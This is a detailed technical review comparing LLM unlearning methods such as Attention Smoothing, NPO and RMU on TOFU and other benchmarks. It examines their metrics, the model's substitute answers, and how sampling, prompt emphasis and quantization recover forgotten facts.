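Deletion requests usually arrive over time. When Tan and colleagues removed TDEC passages four at a time, the utility of every competing method fell noticeably with successive requests, while AS was the most stable. But plain GA did almost no harm when Jang and colleagues removed passages in successive groups, so this decline is not inevitable. To give every method the same data, Tan and colleagues left out the paraphrasing and calibration that ULD normally uses, which put ULD at a disadvantage.

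Zare Zade and colleagues made a model forget TOFU's fictional authors in up to ten steps, covering half of them in one experiment and 90% in another. GA collapsed immediately, and NPO began well but declined. In the hardest sequence, which removed 20 authors per step, the average of utility and forget efficacy stayed near 75 for ASU, compared with about 70 for maximum entropy and 45 for DPO. Maximum entropy had about the same utility as ASU, so its lower average came from forget efficacy, which penalises repetitive text.

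After each step, they measured forgetting only for the authors they had just removed, so they did not test whether authors removed in the first step were still forgotten after the ninth. Tan and colleagues warn that later training can partly reverse earlier unlearning if the retained examples are too similar to what the model has already forgotten.

### Who tuned the baselines

In each of these papers, the new method's designers also chose the settings for GA and NPO. This matters because the standard methods are very sensitive to the learning rate, according to *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025). They barely forget if it is too low and the model collapses if it is too high, so each model and forget set needs its own tuning. Tan and colleagues list a single learning rate for TOFU, 0.0005. Zare Zade and colleagues mostly took their baselines' settings from earlier papers,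 but for the task of unlearning real people they searched over two training lengths and three learning rates. For their own method, they also chose the temperature and loss weight for each task.

NPO does much better with more thorough tuning. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tuned each of eight methods over 27 trials on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B and 20 authors to forget. NPO kept 99% of the original utility and showed less knowledge of the forgotten material than a model trained without it. In Zare Zade and colleagues' experiment with the same number of authors, NPO kept only 75%. The two experiments used different models and utility scores, but the gap between their results is larger than ASU's whole advantage over NPO in utility. RMU's results also vary between papers. It lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 points in Zare Zade and colleagues' test on Zephyr-7B and by almost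 15 in the ADU paper's test on Llama-3.1-8B.

Dorna and colleagues found that, even with better tuning, the ranking of the methods changes with the rule for choosing one tuned model and combining its scores. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore ran about 2,400 settings and compared how much utility each method kept at every level of forgetting. Nobody has yet published such a comparison for AS, ASU or ADU, though Qian and colleagues have tested AS independently at single settings.

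The models in these comparisons are also small and open, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues tested AS on LLaMA-13B but ran no competing method on it. Much of the evidence comes from TOFU, which tests unlearning of facts about invented authors that were only recently added to the model. Tan and colleagues expect knowledge from pretraining to be more entangled with the model's other knowledge, so TOFU results may overstate how well these methods would remove facts about a real person.

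Of the three papers, only the ADU paper compares its method with others that select tokens, namely ALTER and MET, a token-editing method. Tan and colleagues include no such comparison. Neither do Zare Zade and colleagues, although their paper takes its labels for factual words from the work that introduced TPO and shares several authors with it. Given the results Yüce and colleagues got with learned token weights, GA and NPO applied to whole answers are no longer the strongest output-based baselines.

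## What the model says in place of the forgotten fact

A low ROUGE-L score on the forget set shows that the model no longer gives the right answer, but not what it writes instead. The model may give a wrong answer, decline to answer or produce incoherent text, and researchers disagree about which of these counts as success.

### Two questions about Evelyn Desmet

Tan and colleagues print sample answers from each model after unlearning. The GA, NPO and IHL models in this table also had a retain loss:

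| Method | Where was she born? | In which genre does she write? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Brussels, Belgium | Dystopian fiction |
| GA | "Des nobody, a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and evelyn" | Broken text beginning "nobody knows the she works tire" |
| NPO | "everybody." | Broken text beginning "nobody knows the secrets better than Evelyn" |
| IHL | Broken text, then "Evelyn Desmet is a Belgian author" | The correct genre, then broken text |
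| ULD | London, England | Vague praise of her "unique narrative style" |
| AS | "Nobody knows." | "blank." |

ULD, the logit-subtraction method, produces the most natural sentences, but it gives a false birthplace for Desmet and changes Jaime Vasquez's parents from a chef and a writer to a businessman and a housewife. IHL's output reveals Desmet's country. GA's text is broken, but its mention of a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth may be a trace of what the model knew, since it would suit a dystopian novel.

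The answers from AS look like refusals, but "Nobody knows" is false, because Desmet's birthplace is in the TOFU data and Desmet herself would presumably know it. "I don't know" would mean only that the model lacks the information.

AS also probably did not teach the model to refuse, since its loss compares attention weights and includes no examples of refusals. The word "nobody" also appears in samples from GA, NPO and IHL, all trained from the same Llama-2-7B model. Perhaps this model tends to produce the word whenever unlearning disrupts the start of an answer, and after AS it usually stops there. Sometimes it continues and produces garbled text, as in the answer about Vasquez's birth.

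### Reproduction and hallucination rates

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the original content and make two yes-or-no judgements. An answer counts as a reproduction if it reveals the forgotten content, even by paraphrase or implication. It counts as a hallucination if it is coherent but false. Their example is an answer that calls Desmet a romance novelist.

AS had a hallucination rate and a reproduction rate of 0% on the original questions. Both rates were higher for IHL and ULD. GA and NPO caused strong forgetting when used alone, but some of the content returned when they were combined with a retain loss. The AS model's hallucination rate rose to 7% on rephrased or noisy questions and 5% on perturbed ones. Tan and colleagues give no reproduction rate for these altered questions.

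A hallucination rate of 0% doesn't mean the answers were good, because broken text isn't coherent enough to count as a hallucination. A model that answered every question with the same repeated word would also score 0% on both measures. GPT-4 apparently didn't count "Nobody knows" as a hallucination either, although it is coherent and false. Still, AS at its strongest setting did stop the hallucinations that were common under weaker suppression.

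### Should the model guess or refuse?

TOFU's standard is a model trained only on the retain set. This model has no training data about Desmet, but it has learned from examples about the other authors to answer such questions with a place. Its answer would be a guess, and "London, England" would be an ordinary one. It might even guess Brussels, because Desmet is a common surname in Belgium. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls similarity to a retain-only model the gold standard. By that standard, a false answer like ULD's can count as successful unlearning.

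*Unlearners Can Lie* argues that an invented substitute is dishonest and misleads users more than an admission of ignorance. In one example, a model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks, after unlearning with RMU. A model also fails the paper's standard for honesty if it declines a question once and then answers when asked again, so the paper multiplies the share of questions a model refuses by the share of those it refuses a second time. None of the nine methods tested met all the paper's criteria.

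A refusal can also hide knowledge that is still there. In the same paper, a model trained to refuse often declined open questions on hazardous biology but still chose many correct answers in multiple-choice tests. When Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU, they had already pointed out that if a model always declines to discuss a person, its refusals don't show whether the information is gone.

The two standards conflict partly because TOFU trains its retain-only model on many confident answers about authors and no examples of admitting ignorance. A chatbot that had learned to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people would probably say so about Desmet if its developer retrained it without her data, and the retrained model would then also be honest.

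*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) calls this goal "honest ignorance" and pursues it in models that handle both images and text. One part of the training suppresses the answer, another teaches the model to refuse by imitating a copy of itself prompted to act ignorant, and a third protects other knowledge.

### Forget Quality and the exclusion rate

Forget Quality is the more common way to test for likeness to a retain-only model. For each forget-set question, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in a similar form. From these they compute the truth ratio:

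R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponent corrects for the number of tokens in each answer. The right answer is a paraphrase because the model has memorised the original wording, which would inflate its probability. A model that stores the fact usually has an R well below 1, while one that doesn't should assign right and wrong answers about equal probability.

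A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the values of R from the unlearned model with those from the retain-only model. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the first model's values and 44% of the second's lie below some threshold, the gap there is 0.16. Forget Quality is the test's p-value. With n questions per model, small p-values are approximately

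p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

The Top-k exclusion rate measures how often the tokens to be forgotten are absent from the model's k most probable predictions. In their main experiment, with five authors to forget, Tan and colleagues set k to 5:

| Method | Forget Quality | Top-5 exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.53 | 0.93 |
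| IHL | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| ULD | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| AS | 0.17 | 0.97 |

ULD has the best Forget Quality of these methods but the worst exclusion rate, while AS has the worst Forget Quality and one of the best exclusion rates.

Tan and colleagues defend their method's low Forget Quality by rejecting the metric's standard, which is similarity to a model retrained without the forgotten facts. They argue that where false answers are dangerous, a refusal, a minimal reply or silence is better than the guess a retrained model would make. They also warn that a method may make the right token only slightly less likely, so that an adversarial prompt can bring it back. They compare this to safety training that changes only the first few tokens of a response.

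However, Forget Quality depends only on the probabilities the model gives to answers supplied by the test, not on what the model writes. Suppose a model begins nearly every reply with "Nobody", so that "Evelyn" becomes an improbable first word. The right and wrong answers all begin with "Evelyn" and have similar lengths, so their probabilities fall by about the same factor, which cancels in R. A refusal therefore need not reduce Forget Quality. AS more likely scores low because the probability of "Brussels" later in the sentence has changed relative to that of other cities.

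A difference from a retain-only model doesn't show that the output no longer resembles the forgotten knowledge, though Tan and colleagues also take it as evidence of this. The original model, which has unlearned nothing, differs from a retain-only model too. Forget Quality falls whether the right answer is too probable or too improbable, and the high exclusion rate suggests that it is too improbable after AS.

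The gap between AS and ULD is also smaller than it looks from their scores. With 100 questions, AS's score of 0.17 corresponds to a D of about 0.16, and ULD's 0.89 to a D of about 0.08. AS also scores above 0.05, the usual threshold for meaningful forgetting.

The exclusion rate has a different weakness, in that its ideal value isn't necessarily 1. A retain-only model can predict much of the answer's wording, and the five birthplaces it ranks as most likely might well include Brussels. Depending on which tokens the measure covers, ULD's rate of 0.47 could be closer to the retain-only model's rate than AS's 0.97 is. Tan and colleagues would need to report the retain-only model's rate to show what a good value is.

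Cho and colleagues show that a rise in Forget Quality can also mislead. They report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is 0. Using GA to remove two authors from Llama-3.1-8B raised the score from −20.73 to −5.03, still far below the usual threshold of about −1.3. In their examples, the unlearned model still produced the original answers word for word. When they calculated the score from those original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell to −31.05.

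As an alternative, they propose FADE, which samples answers from both models and compares the probability that each model gives to them. It is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions:

FADE = KL(p_retain ‖ p_unlearned) + KL(p_unlearned ‖ p_retain)

FADE would penalise "Nobody knows" heavily if a retain-only model almost never gave that answer. Cho and colleagues tested methods including GA, NPO, DPO and IHL, and found that many left the model further from the retain-only model than it was before unlearning.

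### Why AS scored 0.87 in another paper

*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, the paper that introduced ADU, reports a much higher Forget Quality for AS, 0.87, with an exclusion rate of 0.93. Its experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of Llama-2-7B and removed 20 of TOFU's authors (10%) instead of five. ROUGE-L on the forgotten answers was 0.16 in both experiments, so less thorough forgetting doesn't obviously explain the difference.

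The larger forget set should have made a high score harder to reach. It has 400 questions about twenty authors, and with that many questions a D of 0.16 gives a p-value of about 0.0001. A score of 0.87 requires a much lower D, about 0.04.

The newer model may have responded differently to the same training, perhaps by giving plausible guesses where the older one answered "nobody". The experimental setup may also have raised scores in general, since NPO with KL scored 0.72 there and 0.51 in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

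Another possibility is that the two papers defined the score differently. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines Forget Quality as the p-value, but *SOUL* (2024) uses one minus the p-value. Subtracting from one would turn 0.17 into 0.83, close to the later result, but it would also turn NPO's 0.51 into 0.49, which doesn't match its 0.72. The main text of the ADU paper gives no formula for the score, so the cause remains uncertain. Running both AS models through the same evaluation code would at least rule out a difference in definition.

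### What an odd answer gives away

A guess misinforms the user but hides that something was removed. Zare Zade and colleagues object to gibberish because it reveals the unlearning and may still let someone extract the forgotten information.

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from the originals. They tested RMU and NPO on four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The classifiers could detect unlearning with over 90% accuracy, even from prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. For RMU, classifiers that used the models' internal activations were considerably more accurate than those that used only the text.

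A reader may be able to tell that a model has undergone unlearning from its answers about the forgotten material, without using a classifier. After RMU, Yi-34B produced broken text when asked about a plague attack but answered a question about clustering algorithms normally. An attacker who notices this difference knows which models and topics to target with fine-tuning or adversarial prompting.

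Answering "Nobody knows" could be just as conspicuous. If a chatbot gives a birthplace for every author except Desmet, users may infer that someone asked for her data to be removed. They would still not learn where she was born, but a private person might want to keep the request secret too. Secrecy matters less for hazardous knowledge, since a developer may openly say that it has removed it.

How much the refusal reveals depends on how the model answers questions about people who weren't in its training data. If it also answered "Nobody knows" about newly invented authors, its answer about Desmet wouldn't stand out. Tan and colleagues don't report testing this.

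### Fluent answers and refusals with Attention Smoothing

Zare Zade and colleagues want the model to write coherent text without the forgotten facts. In a case study, they asked several unlearned models to name the author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952. The correct answer is Nikolai Abilov. After ASU, the model replied in a fluent sentence that the author was Yevgeny Grinch. Under Tan and colleagues' rules, this false answer would be a hallucination.

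Both NPO models in the case study also gave an author called Yevgeny, each with a surname beginning "Gri", so the name may come from another author in the training data. If so, it is the kind of guess expected of a retain-only model. The maximum-entropy models' answer, "Nikolai Abkov", was much closer to the truth.

ASU's forget efficacy score doesn't penalise false statements, so a confident false answer can score well. After the model had forgotten 20 authors, a separate language model judged that only 8% of its answers implied the correct answer. If the rest are as fluent and specific as the answer about Grinch, most of what the model writes about these authors is false, but Zare Zade and colleagues don't report a hallucination rate.

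They also combined ASU with refusal training that preserves the original answers to retained questions. Each cell gives utility first and forget efficacy second, with cross-entropy as ASU's retain loss:

| Authors to forget | Refusal training alone | ASU alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 / 60.3 | 76.8 / 82.2 | 76.7 / 80.7 |
| 10 | 75.2 / 60.9 | 73.6 / 77.6 | 76.2 / 83.5 |
| 20 | 74.2 / 61.3 | 73.8 / 78.7 | 75.6 / 86.9 |

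Combining ASU with refusal training had no advantage over ASU alone when there were two authors to forget, but it had the best scores with 10 and 20. This may be because each method was better at lowering a different measure. After refusal training on 20 authors, the model's replies had a ROUGE-L of only 4% against the true answers, but it still gave the tokens of those answers an average probability of 69%. With ASU alone, that probability was 13%, but ROUGE-L was 35%.

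The refusal-training and ASU losses probably complement each other because they mostly act on different text. Refusal training mainly changes how the reply begins, while ASU lowers the probability of "Brussels" after "Evelyn Desmet was born in". The two losses conflict directly only at the first word of the reply.

This makes the combination a better candidate than either method alone for getting a model to forget a fact and reply that it doesn't know, at least in question answering. Zare Zade and colleagues didn't apply it to MUSE's news and books or to WMDP, because refusal training needs questions the model can decline to answer.

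## Independent tests: indirect questions and recovered facts

A model that answers "Nobody knows" when asked where Evelyn Desmet was born may still reveal the answer when asked which continent her birthplace is on, or when asked the same question several times. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, published a benchmark that tests for both kinds of leak. Their comparison included no unlearning method of their own, unlike those in the AS, ASU and ADU papers.

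They tested GA, NPO, RMU, AS, PALU and task vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. GA and NPO had no retain loss. PALU, from *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, evens out the probabilities of the most likely tokens at selected positions. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. They did not test Attention Smoothing or ADU.

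### Six kinds of indirect question

The facts come from the Harry Potter books and from MQuAKE, a collection of real-world facts based on Wikidata. Qian and colleagues combined single facts into questions that take more than one step to answer. GPT-4o wrote the questions, with instructions not to mention the fact to be forgotten. To test indirectly for Louis Joseph's French citizenship, for example, a question asks on which continent he held citizenship and leaves out France. There are six kinds (the alias example is invented):

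| Kind | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|
| Chain | Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and France is in Europe |
| Rule | Quidditch Seekers must catch the Snitch, and Harry Potter is a Seeker |
| Reverse rule | Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X does not, so X is not his student |
| Elimination | The Minister is Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it is not Scrimgeour |
| Alias | What is true of Tom Riddle is true of Lord Voldemort |
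| Shared property | Hedwig and Pigwidgeon are both owls |

Earlier benchmarks mostly used chains. Baracaldo, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that multi-step questions and other names for the same person can bring back facts that a model seemed to have forgotten.

One language model split each question back into its steps, and another checked that the question had a single answer. Human reviewers gave a sample of the questions more than 98 points out of 100. Even so, some of the printed examples don't test the forgotten fact. One asks what Hagrid and the giant share, and the answer is that both are giants. The reverse-rule question states both the rule and the exception, so a model with no knowledge of Dumbledore could answer it by logic alone.

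### Forgetting under direct questions

Qian and colleagues measure forgetting by the relative accuracy drop:

1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A model that goes from 80% correct to 20% has a drop of 75%. They call this "forget quality", but it is unrelated to TOFU's Forget Quality. Before unlearning, the three models answered 83 to 85% of the single-step MQuAKE questions correctly and 61 to 66% of the multi-step ones. On single-step questions, the drops were:

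| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 72.0% | 29.3% | 17.6% |
| NPO | 71.9% | 28.4% | 58.9% |
| Task vectors | 59.0% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| RMU | 22.0% | 17.7% | 50.7% |
| PALU | 21.0% | 80.4% | 61.9% |
| AS | 5.8% | 56.5% | 16.1% |

AS made Qwen3-14B forget roughly twice as much as GA or NPO did, but it had almost no effect on Llama. Most of the other methods also varied widely between models, and only task vectors gave similar results on all three. Qian and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model because the same learning rate could work on one and ruin another. Much of the variation may therefore come from tuning.

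### Where accuracy rose

The multi-step results for AS are stranger. A negative number means that the model answered more questions correctly after unlearning than before:

| Kind of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | −16.3% | 39.8% | 10.5% |
| Rule | −54.8% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Reverse rule | −43.9% | 65.1% | 14.4% |
| Elimination | 71.0% | 78.5% | 35.6% |
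| Alias | 61.5% | 36.7% | 29.1% |
| Shared property | 72.5% | 47.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama, AS raised accuracy on three of the six kinds of question. Accuracy on rule questions rose by 54.8%, which is possible only if the original model got fewer than two-thirds of them right. AS may have changed how the model phrases its answers or made it rely more on the information in the question, neither of which would have much to do with forgetting. PALU also raised Llama's accuracy on rule questions, by 26%.

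The large drops on the other three kinds don't show that Llama forgot the facts either. After AS, the number of direct questions it answered correctly fell by only about 6%, so it had kept nearly all the facts. It seems to have lost the ability to use them in questions about aliases, eliminations and shared properties. RMU and PALU produced the same pattern on Llama, with drops of about 20% on direct questions and 76 to 88% on these three kinds, so the cause is probably not specific to attention. Asking the same kinds of question about facts the model was supposed to keep would show how much of each drop is general damage.

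Elimination questions were among the hardest for GA and NPO to suppress. NPO's drop on them was 31.4% on Llama, 4.7% on Qwen3-14B and 15.9% on Qwen3-32B, much smaller than its drops on direct questions. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains would have overestimated how much NPO removed.

Indirect questions aren't always better at revealing facts, though. Averaged over the six kinds, GA's drop was about 71% on Llama, close to its drop on direct questions. It was about 37% on Qwen3-14B and 28% on Qwen3-32B, both larger than the drops on direct questions. A multi-step question can fail at any step, so damage to reasoning also lowers the score.

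### Three ways to recover an answer

The benchmark then tries to recover the forgotten answers by sampling several replies instead of taking only the most likely one, by emphasising the question's key words in the prompt, and by quantization, which stores the weights with only four bits each. The recovery rate is the share of forgotten answers that come back. Each cell gives the rate for single-step questions, then for multi-step ones:

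| Model and method | Repeated sampling | Key-word emphasis | 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GA | 42.4% / 56.3% | 51.9% / 62.5% | 85.7% / 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 49.2% / 59.1% | 30.9% / 34.0% | 82.3% / 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AS | 78.1% / 66.7% | 78.9% / 59.7% | 55.9% / 49.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, GA | 18.0% / 12.1% | 8.6% / 11.2% | 79.7% / 84.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, NPO | 29.8% / 31.7% | 25.3% / 20.9% | 82.1% / 80.2% |
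| Qwen3-14B, AS | 96.0% / 87.5% | 90.9% / 88.8% | 79.0% / 86.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, GA | 82.6% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 93.3% | 77.7% / 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 39.0% / 47.0% | 34.1% / 37.9% | 86.9% / 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AS | 90.8% / 90.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 4.0% |

Repeated sampling recovered 78 to 96% of the single-step answers that AS had suppressed. This is a serious weakness because repeated sampling doesn't require access to the weights, and chatbots normally sample their replies. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises most unlearning evaluations for checking only the most likely reply. In its tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, leakage also persisted across methods when a model gave several replies.

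Repeated sampling can reveal the right answer even when that answer is unlikely on any single try. An answer with probability 0.2 has about a two-in-three chance of appearing at least once in five tries, since 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. The beginning of a reply can also matter a great deal. In an example from *Leak@k*, once the model had sampled the first sensitive token, it assigned much higher probabilities to the ones that followed.

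The sampling test has no baseline for lucky guesses. If a question asks for a continent, a model that never knew the answer could guess it within a few tries. TOFU avoids this problem with its retain-only model, but no such model exists for real-world facts learned in pretraining.

Key-word emphasis is the test most directly opposed to AS, which trains the model to attend less to content words. On Llama and Qwen3-14B, this test recovered most of the forgotten answers. Other methods may have a related weakness. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary methods such as GA and NPO also work by reducing the model's focus on key words, although the evidence comes from removing words from questions, not from measuring attention weights. Several members of that group also worked on the benchmark, so key-word emphasis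 is a test of their own design.

### Quantization

For GA and NPO, 4-bit quantization recovered facts most consistently, bringing back 78 to 87% of the single-step answers. Developers commonly quantize models to save memory, so they could undo the unlearning by accident.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) gives the usual explanation that unlearning makes small changes to the weights, which rounding erases. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. Qian and colleagues add that the changes are small because larger ones would damage the model's other abilities. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) therefore concentrates larger changes in selected layers, and finds that more of the weights then round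 to a different value.

A similar effect might explain why quantization recovered none of the single-step answers after AS on Qwen3-32B. AS changes a small part of the model, and Qian and colleagues trained it at a higher learning rate than most of the other methods, so its changes may have been large enough to survive rounding. Adapters stored separately at full precision would also keep their changes, so the result may depend on whether the adapters were merged into the weights before rounding.

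But this doesn't explain why key-word emphasis also recovered nothing on Qwen3-32B, or why sampling recovered 91%. The two tests that scored zero both take only the model's most likely reply, while the sampling test allows others. Perhaps AS had taught this model to start its replies with a useless phrase, as the "Nobody knows" of Tan and colleagues' model might suggest, and sampling sometimes avoided that phrase. If so, the zeros are weak evidence that the facts are gone, and the 91% suggests that most of them are still there.

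A score of zero could also mean that the altered prompt or the quantization broke the model, since the judge marks gibberish as incorrect. PALU, too, scored 0% under quantization on this model. Testing the quantized models on facts they should have kept would help distinguish robust forgetting from broken output.

### How much stays forgotten

Comparing recovery rates alone can mislead, because each rate is a percentage of only the answers that the model had forgotten. On Llama, AS lowered accuracy on single-step questions from 82.9% to about 78%, a net loss of about five answers per 100 questions. The net loss was about 60 for GA and NPO. AS's recovery rate of 78% therefore amounts to about four recovered answers per 100 questions, while GA's 42% amounts to about 25.

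The few answers that AS suppressed on Llama may also have been uncertain to begin with. Almost any small change to a model will make some uncertain correct answers wrong, and sampling will often recover them. The high recovery rate on Llama is therefore weak evidence about AS in particular. The Qwen3-14B result is more informative, because AS suppressed more than half of the correct answers and sampling recovered 96% of those suppressed.

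The relative accuracy drop F and the recovery rate R can be combined into one number. If a share F of the originally correct answers disappears and a share R of those comes back, then F(1 − R) is still missing. For AS on Qwen3-14B under repeated sampling, this is 56.5% × 0.04, or about 2.3%. The table applies this to single-step questions, using the most successful of the three recovery tests for each model and method:

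| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 10.3% | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| NPO | 12.7% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Task vectors | 36.0% | 20.5% | 29.8% |
| RMU | 5.8% | 11.4% | 33.6% |
| PALU | 20.2% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| AS | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

These numbers are approximate because the calculation treats the net fall in accuracy as the number of forgotten answers. If a model also got some questions right that it had previously got wrong, it forgot more answers than the net fall.

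AS, GA and NPO all leave little forgotten by this measure, but GA and NPO have low values mainly because of quantization, which someone who can only send questions to a chatbot cannot do. Using only the other two tests, NPO would keep about 36% of the answers hidden on Llama, 20% on Qwen3-14B and 36% on Qwen3-32B. GA would do about as well on the first two models but keep only 1% hidden on Qwen3-32B. The table's values for AS would not change, because repeated sampling or key-word emphasis was already the most successful test against it on every model. NPO therefore protected facts against persistent questioning much better than AS did in these experiments.

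### The cost in other abilities

The benchmark measures utility as the share of the original model's score that remains on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On Llama, RMU kept 99.2% and PALU 49.9%, so PALU's resistance to recovery on that model came with the loss of half its reasoning ability. Qian and colleagues plot the utility of AS on a radar chart but don't give a number. They conclude that none of the six methods combines thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and preserved utility.

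At least one number in that comparison doesn't fit the rest of the paper. The text gives PALU's forget quality on Llama as 93.0%, but PALU's largest drop on any kind of question with that model was 80.6%. The 87.1% given for its robustness does match, because PALU's highest recovery rate on Llama was 12.9%.

Big-Bench Hard also doesn't test neighbouring knowledge, where AS had its clearest advantage in Tan and colleagues' experiments. GA and NPO produced stronger forgetting on Llama, but they may also have damaged similar facts, especially since they had no retain loss to protect those facts. The benchmark therefore can't show whether AS better balances forgetting a fact with keeping its neighbours.

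### Was AS trained properly?

Tan and colleagues measured near-total forgetting on TOFU, so a drop of only 5.8% on Llama suggests that the two groups may not have run the same method in practice. Training length is an obvious difference, since Qian and colleagues trained every method for two to five epochs, while AS needed 20 to 24 in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But fewer epochs don't necessarily mean less training, because an epoch is longer when the forget set is larger. Tan and colleagues' five-author experiment presented 100 examples 20 times, or 2,000 in total, while five epochs with 1,000 facts to forget would present 5,000.

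The models had learned MQuAKE's facts in pretraining, probably from many different texts, so these facts may also be harder to remove than TOFU's facts about invented authors.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, AS worked well on hazardous knowledge that the models had also learned in pretraining, and two of those models were also in Qian and colleagues' benchmark. The accuracies that Chen and colleagues report on WMDP's biology questions correspond to relative drops of 52% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 58% on Qwen3-14B. The drop on Qwen3-14B is close to Qian and colleagues' 56.5%, but the drop on Llama is nine times theirs. NPO with KL lowered Llama's biology accuracy by 22% in Chen and colleagues' paper, compared with 72% for NPO without a retain loss in the benchmark. So AS had a larger effect than NPO on Llama in Chen and colleagues'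 paper, but a smaller one in the benchmark.

This points to the settings that Qian and colleagues used for AS on Llama. They say they chose configurations that produced meaningful forgetting without catastrophic damage, but a drop of 5.8% is hardly meaningful. Qian and colleagues may also have used a somewhat different version of AS because of the formulas missing from Tan and colleagues' paper.

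Qian and colleagues print the retain loss as KL(A_current ‖ A_retain), reversing the original order of the two distributions. In this order, the loss barely corrects attention that has almost vanished, so it protects names in retained text poorly.

This would be more likely to harm retained knowledge than to weaken forgetting, but it might have reduced forgetting indirectly if the extra damage led Qian and colleagues to choose gentler settings. The order makes little difference while attention stays close to its target, because both versions are approximately ½ Σ ε²/ã when each weight differs from its target ã by a small amount ε. The reversal may also be only a printing error that does not affect the code.

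Checking whether the attention weights had reached their targets after training would settle much of this. If they had, and the model still answered 94% as many questions, then suppressing attention to the chosen words doesn't make Llama forget these facts. If they hadn't, the experiment provides little evidence about AS, because training never made the change the method requires.

### What the designers of AS and ADU concede

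Tan and colleagues claim only to suppress behaviour, and they accept that probing or extraction techniques could expose remaining traces of the knowledge. They also consider AS a poor choice for updating a fact or reducing a bias, where the model should still discuss the subject. For future work, they propose combining AS with edits to the internal representations and testing more rigorously for remaining traces.

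They expect the traces to be inaccessible under standard conditions, but the sampling results challenge this, at least for Qwen3-14B. In their tests on reworded TOFU questions, the forgotten tokens were seldom among the model's 50 most likely predictions, so sampling should rarely produce them. Either their AS model had forgotten much more thoroughly than Qian and colleagues' models, or the exclusion rate doesn't capture other ways a model can reach the answer. Repeated sampling on the original TOFU model would show which explanation is right.

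Chen and colleagues, who designed ADU, chose a different set of attacks to test it. They divided six attacks on WMDP knowledge into two groups. The first group changes the framing of the prompt through added examples, masking or role-play. The second adapts how it tries to retrieve the knowledge, and includes repeated sampling and questioning over several turns. For each group, they report the highest accuracy that any attack achieved on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

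ADU had the lowest accuracy in both groups, although changes of framing raised accuracy less for AS than for ADU. The adaptive attacks raised accuracy least for ADU, with AS and ALU next. ALU works through prompts and doesn't change the weights. This suggests that suppressing selected links resists repeated sampling better than suppressing attention to words everywhere. But these figures are accuracies on four-option questions, not recovery rates, so they can't be compared directly with Qian and colleagues' results.

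Chen and colleagues did not test ADU with quantization, which did the most damage to GA and NPO, and they list stronger guarantees against recovery as future work. Neither paper includes a test of fine-tuning the unlearned models on forgotten material, which quickly undid the unlearning from GA, NPO and RMU in Tian and Zhou's tests. AS and ADU leave the feed-forward weights unchanged, so there is little reason to expect either to resist fine-tuning for longer.
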